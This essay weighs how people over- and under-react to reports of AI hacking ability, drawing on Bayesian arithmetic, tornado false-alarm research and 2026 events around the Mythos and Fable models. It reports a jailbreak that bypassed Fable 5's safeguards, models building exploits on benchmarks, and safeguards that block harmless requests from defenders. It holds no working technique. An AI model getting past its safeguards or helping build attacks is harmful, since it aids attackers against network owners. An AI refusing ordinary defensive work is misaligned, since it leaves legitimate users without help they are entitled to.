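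The closest evidence on reactions to vivid events comes from studies of the general public. In *Fear over facts* (2024), Dor, Shandler and colleagues surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and found that they interpreted the attack to match their existing beliefs about cyberattacks. If that applies more widely, one dramatic incident can push the views of worried and sceptical audiences further apart. The Cardiff work on whether people notice the difference between "linked to" and "can cause" in health news also used ordinary readers.

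None of these experiments showed security staff or officials a headline about AI hacking. Experiments on security specialists are rare and small. Reid, in a University of Georgia dissertation on fear and optimism about cyber conflict, tested 1,000 US residents but only 64 cyber experts, split into two groups of 32, which is enough to reliably detect only large differences. Results from the public may carry over, since officials and online volunteers reacted similarly in the 2017 experiments, and Friedman found officials about as overconfident as 775 online volunteers who took the same survey as one of his groups.

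### One report, several readers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should change a belief. The numbers in this example are invented, but the situation resembles April 2026. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can breach defended networks, then reads a report that it took over a simulated network with no defenders. The reader thinks the chance of seeing such a report is 90% if the model can breach defended networks and 60% if it can't, because many weaker models could also take over an undefended network.

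It helps to picture 100 such models. Twenty can breach defended networks, and 18 of those produce the report. Eighty can't, and 48 of those produce it anyway. Of the 66 models with a report, 18 have the ability:

18 / (18 + 48) ≈ 27%

The report should therefore raise the belief that the model has the ability from 20% to 27%. An official who treats the test as a direct demonstration assumes that a model without the ability would almost never pass, perhaps 5% of the time. Only 4 of the 80 weaker models would then pass, so 18 of the 22 passing models would have the ability, and the official's belief rises to about 82%.

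A practitioner who has heard many false claims may make the opposite mistake, assuming that the report would appear whatever the model can do and so leaving their belief at 20%. Distrust should reduce a report's effect, but should remove it only if the source is worthless. If half of all sources would announce a success regardless of the truth, and the other half behave as before, the belief should rise to about 23%.

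| How the reader treats the report | Chance of the report if the model can | Chance if it can't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As success on an easy test | 0.90 | 0.60 | 27% |
| As a direct demonstration | 0.90 | 0.05 | 82% |
| As noise | Same either way | Same either way | 20% |
| As noise from half of all sources | 0.95 | 0.80 | 23% |

The practitioner's error is small after one report, since 20% is much closer to 27% than 82% is, but it grows with each report ignored. Five independent reports of the same strength should raise the belief to about 65%, and a practitioner who ignored them all would still be at 20%. The official can use the same arithmetic and raise the belief too far by counting one report five times. A company director who heard the April warning about Mythos Preview from five sources had mostly heard one report.

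Five successes on different undefended networks would not be fully independent evidence either, because none of them involves active defenders. One success against active defenders would be stronger evidence than another easy pass. If a capable model would succeed with probability 0.7 and an incapable one with probability 0.1, that result would raise the belief that the model is capable from 27% to about 72%. Easy tests are more informative when a model fails them. A failure on the undefended network would have lowered the original 20% to about 6%, assuming the evaluators gave the model a fair chance.

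Different beliefs can justify the same action. Suppose that, if the model has the ability, a company faces a 10% chance this year of a breach that would cost $50 million. A $500,000 precaution that prevents the breach is worth buying for anyone who thinks the model is more than 10% likely to have the ability, so all the readers in the table should buy it. If the precaution costs $2 million, the threshold rises to 40%, and only the official who misread the test would buy it. Exaggeration therefore matters most for expensive measures, and an official who orders a cheap one may have understood the result correctly.

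### Are practitioners better calibrated?

Practitioners have a clear advantage because they regularly find out whether they were right. An analyst who dismisses an alarm as false may learn by the afternoon that it was real, while an official who warns of a national threat may wait years to find out. Practitioners' view of the danger in early 2026 also turned out to be fairly accurate. One respondent to the national security survey expected AI systems to be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations", which is close to the British NCSC's report in November of more and faster attacks on familiar weaknesses.

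They did less well on timing. In May, some of the people Reuters spoke to doubted that access to such a model would immediately enable attackers to carry out new hacking operations. They were right for about four months. The same analysis included a warning that this might not last. The early user said that Mythos Preview could find flaws with much less detailed instructions than older models needed, which lowers the skill an attacker requires. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected attackers' remaining difficulties with computing power and harnesses to be "solved pretty quickly".

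Practitioners' experience goes out of date when AI's hacking ability changes this fast. Suppose an incident responder has handled 200 break-ins over the past two years and found no case in which AI did the hacking. If nothing had changed in that time, this would be good evidence that AI did the hacking in less than about 1.5% of break-ins. But the AI Security Institute has estimated a slower and a faster rate of growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Over two years, that length would have grown about eightfold at the slower rate and more than thirtyfold at the faster one. The responder's oldest cases therefore involve much weaker tools, and last year's cases are not a much better guide to next year.

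The same problem appears in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (17 September 2026), in which security experts responded to a summer of break-ins by AI agents. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne took the break-ins seriously but thought people were using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, last or escape the police.

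Martin's demand is fair, since defenders can't prepare for an attack that nobody describes. But a missing explanation is weak evidence that the attack is impossible, especially since a company may have good reasons to keep the details private. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued more specifically that there was "zero chance" Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need machines that exist only in data centres. That is a strong reason to doubt that scenario, but it doesn't cover attackers who pay to use a model where it already runs or who download an open-weight one.

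The hacker who breached about 100 companies with AI agents began the attacks eight days after the article appeared. More than nine in ten targets withstood them, which supports part of what the experts said. But anyone who took "not inevitable" as a reason to postpone basic repairs had only about a week to make them before the attacks began.

Officials hear more warnings, but several national security respondents thought their colleagues also underestimated how quickly AI was improving. An official can be alarmed by a headline and still plan as though the next model were years away. One respondent wrote of such colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan."

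## The costs of reacting too strongly

An exaggerated threat does most of its harm when someone acts on it. A company may buy protection it doesn't need, a government may withdraw a tool that defenders use, or an engineer may install a fix so quickly that it breaks something. Each of these actions could also be the right response to a real threat, so judging a reaction requires estimating what it could have prevented.

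### When a precaution is worth its price

A precaution pays for itself on average when

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance of an attack, e is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution, including any disruption.

Suppose a company can spend $200,000 on monitoring that would halve the damage from a $10 million breach. The monitoring saves $5 million if the breach happens, so it is worth buying whenever the chance of a breach is above 4%:

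$200,000 ÷ (0.5 × $10,000,000) = 0.04

| True chance of a breach | Average loss prevented | Average result of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | Loses $150,000 |
| 4% | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| 10% | $500,000 | Gains $300,000 |

If a vendor reports a 10% chance when the truth is 1%, a company that believes the report and buys the monitoring wastes $150,000 on average. If the chance really is 10% and the company dismisses the report as hype, it misses an average net saving of $300,000. Exaggerating the chance from 5% to 10% would cost this company nothing, because it should buy the monitoring either way.

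With these numbers, ignoring an accurate report costs twice as much as acting on an inflated one, so a company that can't tell the two apart should act on every report unless more than two-thirds are inflated. If the monitoring costs $400,000 instead, acting on an inflated report wastes $350,000, while ignoring an accurate one forgoes only $100,000. Acting on every report then makes sense only if fewer than about 22% are inflated.

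People argue mostly about p, but e can matter just as much. Taking away one tool prevents little if attackers can do the same thing with another, so e depends on what other tools they have. If e in the example were 0.02 instead of 0.5, the threshold for p would rise from 4% to 100%, and no warning, however accurate, would justify the expense.

The rule is based on averages, so a small firm that would go bankrupt from a $10 million loss may sensibly buy protection below the threshold, as people do when they insure a house. The rule also assumes that whoever decides counts the whole cost, but officials who restrict a product don't pay for most of the disruption, so they can easily underestimate C.

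### False alarms and the next warning

A false alarm may make people take the next warning less seriously. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for this effect because forecasters record which ones came true. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The study used casualties instead of what people say they would do, but it is only indirect evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, because it didn't observe whether anyone had ignored one.

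In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response. People in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, and each extra percentage point was associated with about 2% lower odds. They didn't seem to know that their counties had more false alarms. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings in most areas were false alarms. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, and something else about those counties may explain it.

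Other researchers found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. On average, respondents estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39%, while the real figure for their counties was about 87%. The real ratio did not predict whether they reported taking shelter or other precautions. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, and 38% said they would second-guess it. When respondents' feelings changed after a false alarm, they most often felt relief. Trainor and colleagues also cite earlier studies of hurricanes and floods, which found that false alarms made people little or no less likely to respond.

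I think the evidence supports a real but modest effect from false alarms, smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The survey answers are weaker evidence than the casualty records, because it is easy to tell a researcher that you will shelter next time. But only a few studies find the effect, and they disagree on how it works.

Staying quiet can also damage credibility. Lim and colleagues describe work by Ripberger and others which found that missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, as false alarms did. The service has since raised its threshold for issuing warnings, which cuts false alarms but means more missed storms and less time to take cover, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time affect casualties about equally,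 so shortening warning time to cut false alarms would not reduce casualties. Better forecasts do reduce them, and the equivalent for AI hacking is better tests of hacking ability.

Tornado warnings are an imperfect guide to warnings about AI hacking. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, whereas an AI hacking warning can require weeks of work, so people may tire of AI warnings faster. Everyone can also see whether a tornado came once the warning ends, but a security team that patches in a hurry may never learn whether anyone would have attacked. One finding about tornado warnings may still apply to AI warnings. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, most of those who understood the term also mentioned, without being asked, whether the warning had been justified. A warning that accurately described weak evidence may therefore damage trust less than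 one that exaggerated it, even if nothing happens in either case.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, which used it for defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees.

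The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government explained its reasons poorly. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) relays an Axios report in which an administration official said another company had claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic later identified that company as Amazon and said Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards.

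Mythos 5 had few safeguards to bypass, and only vetted defenders could use it. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards was a reason to restrict Fable 5, but not an obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from the people protecting networks. Officials may have had other grounds for that. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department later assessed "diversion risks", which would include the wrong people gaining access to the model.

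The legal grounds were also broader than the stated worry. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country. The department didn't say which military uses it had in mind. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The law is unsettled on whether a foreigner who types a question into a chatbot receives an "export", and a company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

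Still, officials had reason to worry. Because the two models shared a core, only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability, which Anthropic described as better than that of all but the most skilled human experts. A general way to bypass those safeguards would have been a serious problem, and the government had to judge the report within three days of the models' release.

### What the bypass added

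Anthropic replied in a statement on 12 June that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It said the government had so far provided only verbal evidence, and that a demonstration had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow weakness. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new models from every leading company.

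Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller and slightly less reassuring account. The first statement had mentioned only that the model found flaws, but in one case it had also produced code showing how to exploit one. When the company tested eight other models on that flaw, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight produced the same demonstration. Several weaker models also found the same set of vulnerabilities.

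More than 100 independent security leaders, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, made a similar argument in an open letter to the government, according to SC Media. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could replicate the result. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos added that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. Only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

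In the decision rule, this was a dispute about e. If anyone blocked from Fable 5 could get the same help from Kimi, which the Commerce Department couldn't switch off, the order prevented very little of the loss, however large that loss might be. The evidence that other models could give the same help is good but incomplete. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, although it named models that others could test. Even if those models matched the examples in one report, that doesn't prove the bypass could never have produced anything worse. Anthropic believed the bypass reached only behaviour it had blocked as a margin of safety.

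Riegler and colleagues treat the whole episode as a disagreement about how to measure "what was gained, by which component, over what baseline". In June there was no agreed way to measure this, and Anthropic and its partners only began drafting a common severity scale afterwards.

### The test that ended it

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) eventually tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports that they examined both the original safeguards and an improved set, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and called the recipients "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned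 the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Riegler and colleagues, the government attached conditions about detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that CAISI had tested the new safeguards but didn't mention the old ones. A reader would conclude that weak safeguards had caused the crisis and stronger ones had solved it. But if CAISI also found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the order was probably a response to a much smaller problem than officials believed.

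The test evaluated safeguards, not what the bypass added to existing tools, and it took place after the government had acted. The public heard about the favourable finding mainly through Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to quote it. The finding is still strong evidence because it came from the department that had imposed the controls.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether security was the real motive, CyberScoop reported. He pointed to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls. The quick restoration suggests that officials were willing to change their minds, but it doesn't explain why they chose such a broad order.

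The government could have responded more narrowly by setting a deadline for a fix and leaving the models running. The signatories of the open letter, as quoted by Defense One (2026), asked for transparent enforcement that gave companies "appropriate time" to fix a problem. Anthropic built the improved safeguard in about two weeks, and it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. A deadline would have left the bypass open in the meantime, so the choice depended on how dangerous the bypass was, which officials hadn't yet measured.

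### What defenders lost

The order took tools away from defenders as well as possible attackers. Security teams use models like Fable 5 to find mistakes in their own code before someone else does. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". He sells security products, so he isn't neutral, but he has a point about any restriction that law-abiding users obey and criminals can avoid.

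Allies also lost access, and Axios reported that their cyber capabilities suffered. Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its international partners when the controls ended. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that Washington should want allies to strengthen their infrastructure, citing Japan, where American military bases depend on local power, water and communications.

In a letter of 13 May, a month before the order, members of Congress warned that AI could now find flaws on a scale that existing processes couldn't handle (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They concluded that defenders needed the models sooner, and asked the national cyber director to expand controlled access for those who were trusted. Commerce also took the threat seriously, but decided that fewer people should have the models.

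The harm from the 19 days is hard to measure because nobody can count the flaws that defenders would have found. The harm also continued after 1 July. Anthropic admitted that its improved safeguard flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends the blocked requests to an older model. Fable 5's safeguards were already so strict before the order that security professionals joked about them on the day of its release.

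Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, had signed the open letter because she thought the order would weaken defence. After the models returned, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". She argues that when a model refuses to look for a bug, the bug stays in place. That is right for bugs attackers can find by other means, but the argument is weaker for bugs that only the best models can find, because a refusal at least slows attackers down. Defenders and attackers asking about the same flaw may type nearly identical words, so stricter safeguards will always block some of both.

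### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of technical failures hit large organisations within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the causes each organisation gave.

| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and other workplace tools | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix begun over the summer |
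| Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US stopped for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | Delayed banking transactions | A software bug |
| Apple | Apple Music and the App Store | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance, involving security patches |

The nationwide halt to flights was the longest in 25 years. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them, and the companies agreed. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

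Speculation went well beyond this evidence. McMillan (2026) reported in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that people on social media feared cyberattacks, AI and further failures. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the technology company Infoblox, described "hysteria". When a friend asked the security chief of the software company Salesforce whether she should change all her passwords, he told her to "calm down and carry on".

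The fear had some basis, which made it harder to dispel. Researchers were using AI to find serious flaws in software that runs much of the internet, including the programming language PHP, and organisations were rushing to fix them. These fixes can themselves cause outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after patching for the PHP flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be accurate, since an agency can schedule an urgent patch.

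So AI probably contributed to one outage on the list by finding flaws that needed patches. Attributing the others to AI as well would be a new exaggeration. Microsoft did not explain what its summer fix was for, and routers and banking programs can fail without AI. McMillan's article had a subheading about patches "coming in fast…and messy", which fits the NSA and the smaller disruptions from PHP repairs better than the outages that most people noticed.

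The false rumours also did not show that attacks were imaginary. On 24 November a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that attackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. It was unclear who did it or whether they used AI. Anyone who had learned from the previous week's rumours to dismiss every report of an attack would have been wrong about this one.

### The price of a hurried patch

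Rushing out a patch reduces the risk of a breach but increases the risk of breaking the system. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a system failure that costs $1 million. Installing it immediately then costs $20,000 on average. Testing it for three days removes that risk but leaves the flaw open during that time, and a breach would cost $5 million.

If the chance of a breach is 0.05% a day, waiting costs about $7,500 on average, so the company should test first. If the chance is 1% a day, waiting costs about $150,000, and it should install the patch at once. The two choices cost the same at about 0.13% a day. A frightening headline about AI can raise a team's estimate above that level without changing the real chance.

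How quickly an organization should patch therefore varies from system to system. A web server that anyone can reach is much more exposed than an internal network, which is why the NCSC's advice to patch within hours applied to internet-facing systems. A manager who hears only "patch everything now" may rush to patch a payroll system that outsiders can't reach, and risk an outage for little protection.

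Better patches can also change the calculation. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. As long as that remains true, faster discovery will keep adding to the repairs that people must check by hand.

### Diverted money and staff

A company with a fixed security budget loses more from an inflated threat than the $150,000 wasted in the first example. Suppose it has only $200,000, which it could spend on monitoring for the 1% threat or on repairing old flaws that carry a 6% chance of the same $10 million breach. Either measure would halve the damage from the breach it addresses. The repairs would prevent $300,000 of loss on average and the monitoring $50,000, so choosing the monitoring leaves the company's average loss $250,000 higher.

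Good figures on diverted budgets are scarce. Few leaders in the SANS survey had shifted their priorities towards defending against AI-enabled threats, which suggests that large-scale diversion of budgets was uncommon before the summer of 2026. The survey measured priorities rather than spending, and we can't tell from it whether the leaders who shifted were overreacting.

Skilled staff may be in shorter supply than money. McMillan reported that incident responders, the specialists companies call after a break-in, were so busy in November that they were turning clients away. He attributed this to real AI-driven attacks as well as the flood of patches, so alarm does not explain all of it. But false alarms do the most harm when responders are this busy, because time spent checking whether a failed update was an attack delays help for companies with real intruders.

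Some reactions to an inflated AI threat are still useful. A working patch blocks a human hacker as well as an AI agent, so a team deciding whether to patch should count every attack the patch would stop. A team that overestimates the share of attacks that use AI may still be right to patch. Products that claim to detect only AI-written malware are a riskier purchase, because nearly all of their value depends on how many attacks use such malware.

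## The costs of dismissing a real result as hype

Calling a result hype is also a claim, and it can go beyond the evidence. Critics may mean that the result is false, that older tools could already do the same, that it won't matter outside a laboratory, or that the company wants publicity. Evidence for one of these charges doesn't support the others. For instance, if a cheap model can do the same work, the threat is larger, because more people can afford to use it.

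### The AISLE test

In spring 2026, many critics of the Mythos announcement relied on one experiment by the security firm AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE founder Fort described testing eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE builds its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

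One flaw was in the FreeBSD operating system. A function copied data from the network into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could overwrite the memory beyond that space. All eight models detected this, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a comparison that gives the wrong answer for very large numbers. Only one model identified the whole problem, and another described the code as "robust to such scenarios".

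Fort gave each model the flawed function, often with hints about what to consider, whereas Mythos Preview searched whole programs. He wrote that his results were an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unguided search.

The experiment also didn't test whether the models could build a working exploit. Fort asked them to explain how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and most gave sensible answers. The hard part was that the flaw gives an attacker about 304 bytes to work with, while Anthropic's exploit needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview solved this by splitting its exploit across 15 network requests. None of the other models proposed that, and nobody ran the alternatives they suggested.

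Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a check that a critic had proposed, showing the models the FreeBSD function after its repair. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed version all 18 times, but also flagged the repaired version 12 times out of 18. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, a tool with those rates would raise about 666 false alarms for every real find. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks unusually like a flawed one.

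Other firms then ran their own versions. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file instead of one function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 split each file into sections and inspect them one at a time. AISLE's follow-up, which Fort described in *System Over Model*, used a simple scanner that examines every file and then reviews its own findings.

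| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, original test | The function, with context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Main finding in 2 of 8 attempts at best | Never in full |
| Semgrep | The function | 8 of 8 attempts for each of three leading models | In full in 1 of 8 attempts at best |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model split up | Both models, every attempt | Opus 4.6 every time, GPT-5.4 never |
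| Fort, follow-up | The file, inside a scanner | 13 of 18 attempts | No result claimed |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts and found it in all three of Vidoc's, so the harness made a large difference. AISLE's scanner also cut the false alarms on the repaired FreeBSD code to 1 in 18. It then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core, and the firm reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising results. A maintainer confirmed that at least one was a real bug. All of this cost under $100.

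Public models could therefore do much of the finding if the software around them was good. But AISLE gave its scanner the file that contained the showcase flaw, so its test doesn't show whether the flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 results that people checked. All three firms also sell security products and knew in advance that there was something to find.

### How critics cited the AISLE test

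People left out the result's limits as they passed it on, just as they leave test conditions out of alarming stories. One online discussion was titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, although the small models had been given the relevant code. A commenter there compared this to telling a needle from a single straw. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* stated the limits, including that the tests did not cast doubt on the model's overall performance, but few readers would guess that from the headline. In his writing, Schneier distinguished finding a flaw from using it in an attack, but the summary of a later interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, has him saying that many smaller models are "just as capable".

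Newport counted the experiment twice, first citing the chief executive of Hugging Face as having run the showcase flaws through small models, then citing Fort's test as a further, similar finding. A reader pointed out that the chief executive had been quoting Fort. Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent had checked them. Marcus was more careful, writing in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open-weight models could do a fair amount of what Mythos could "in a simplified preparation".

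*Against credulous AI hype* cites AISLE without mentioning its limits, but it also contains the basis for a better criticism. It notes that in one of Anthropic's exploit tests, Mythos Preview succeeded fully 72% of the time, nearly always by using the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%. That is a good reason to doubt that the 72% measured general skill, and to test the model on many different flaws.

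### Building exploits and finding flaws

Two such tests appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on them. One of them, ExploitBench, covered 41 fixed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine at the time. A model received a flawed version of the engine along with the repair, and had to build an attack in 16 measurable steps, the last of which was running any code it chose inside the engine. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model in Anthropic's runs reached it on any flaw, and the only other success on the public scoreboard was 2 of 41 with a private harness.

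ExploitGym is broader, with 898 fixed flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. With two hours for each flaw and some standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (about 17%), while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did so in 15 (about 2%).

Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, though ExploitBench's makers then checked Anthropic's results and transcripts. Neither test measures the ability to find flaws, and AISLE's original experiment mostly tested that ability, so the two sets of results hardly conflict.

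The most useful independent summary is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale. Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. According to Epoch, some people had thought the two were level because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or benchmarks on which both models were already near the top score.

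The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. Epoch couldn't separate the effect of the better model from that of the extra spending.

Critics often cited curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the lead maintainer said he saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. That is fair evidence that Mythos is not much better at finding flaws, but weak evidence about the danger to other projects, since few have been checked as thoroughly. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of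 models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* also ranked Mythos 15th of 17 setups at finding one type of web flaw, though it scored Mythos by a different method from the others.

Wiblin estimated in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from about 25 in 2025 to about 65 with a new harness and Opus 4.6, and then to 423 in April, 271 of them from work with Mythos. On those figures, both the harness and the model contributed a lot.

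Epoch concluded that the hacking abilities weren't just hype and that, if they became widely available, software users would have to patch much faster. I think that was the best reading of the evidence in June. Someone who dismissed the abilities as hype would have been partly right about finding flaws but badly wrong about exploiting them.

### Open-weight models and the August letter

Similar ability reached freely downloadable models within months. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the US government's CAISI judged that it matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, but later estimated it at 4 to 7 months, which left defenders less time.

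On 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai's scores, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, put the model slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but behind it on the harder ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). The near-tie on CyberGym means little because Epoch had already described that test as essentially saturated. On ExploitBench, though, GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's 24.4% in two months.

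On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months and that there was "a limited window" to strengthen defences. They asked organisations to treat cyber defence like an urgent incident, governments to pay for protecting essential services, and AI companies to give defenders access to models, money and training. They set no targets or deadlines, even for themselves.

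Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organisations "only have months to prepare", which makes the letter's vague window sound more like a fixed deadline. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) stayed closer to the letter's wording. AI-assisted attacks did rise from September, as the British NCSC later reported, but the letter had been easy to dismiss as marketing because several signatories sell the tools it recommends.

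### October 2026

Several serious software flaws became public within a few weeks in October. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists flaws in PHP, the code-hosting software GitLab, the AI tool LiteLLM and several other products. GitLab released fixes on 12 October and then had to patch another flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026).

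PHP worried people most, because a large share of websites run on it. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported two flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server, both with a severity score of 9.2. Mowshowitz's *The Hackening* (2026) collected accounts of several teams finding the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol. Dan Lorenc, whose company helped test the fixes, heard on a Friday that something was coming in PHP, and his team found the same flaw that night by asking a leading model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP".

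The PHP team planned to publish its fixes on 21 October, but the details leaked more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attackers had been using the flaw since 17 October. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and several other sites shut down to wait for the fix. The Internet Archive detected attacks, went offline briefly, and came back after its staff used Claude to repair older versions of PHP.

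### Flaws found, flaws exploited and harm done

Both sides in the argument over hype often switch between discovered flaws, dangerous flaws, and successful attacks without saying so. A rise in flaws found can be good news if defenders find them first. The flaws become dangerous when attackers learn of them before users have installed a fix, and they do harm when an attack succeeds.

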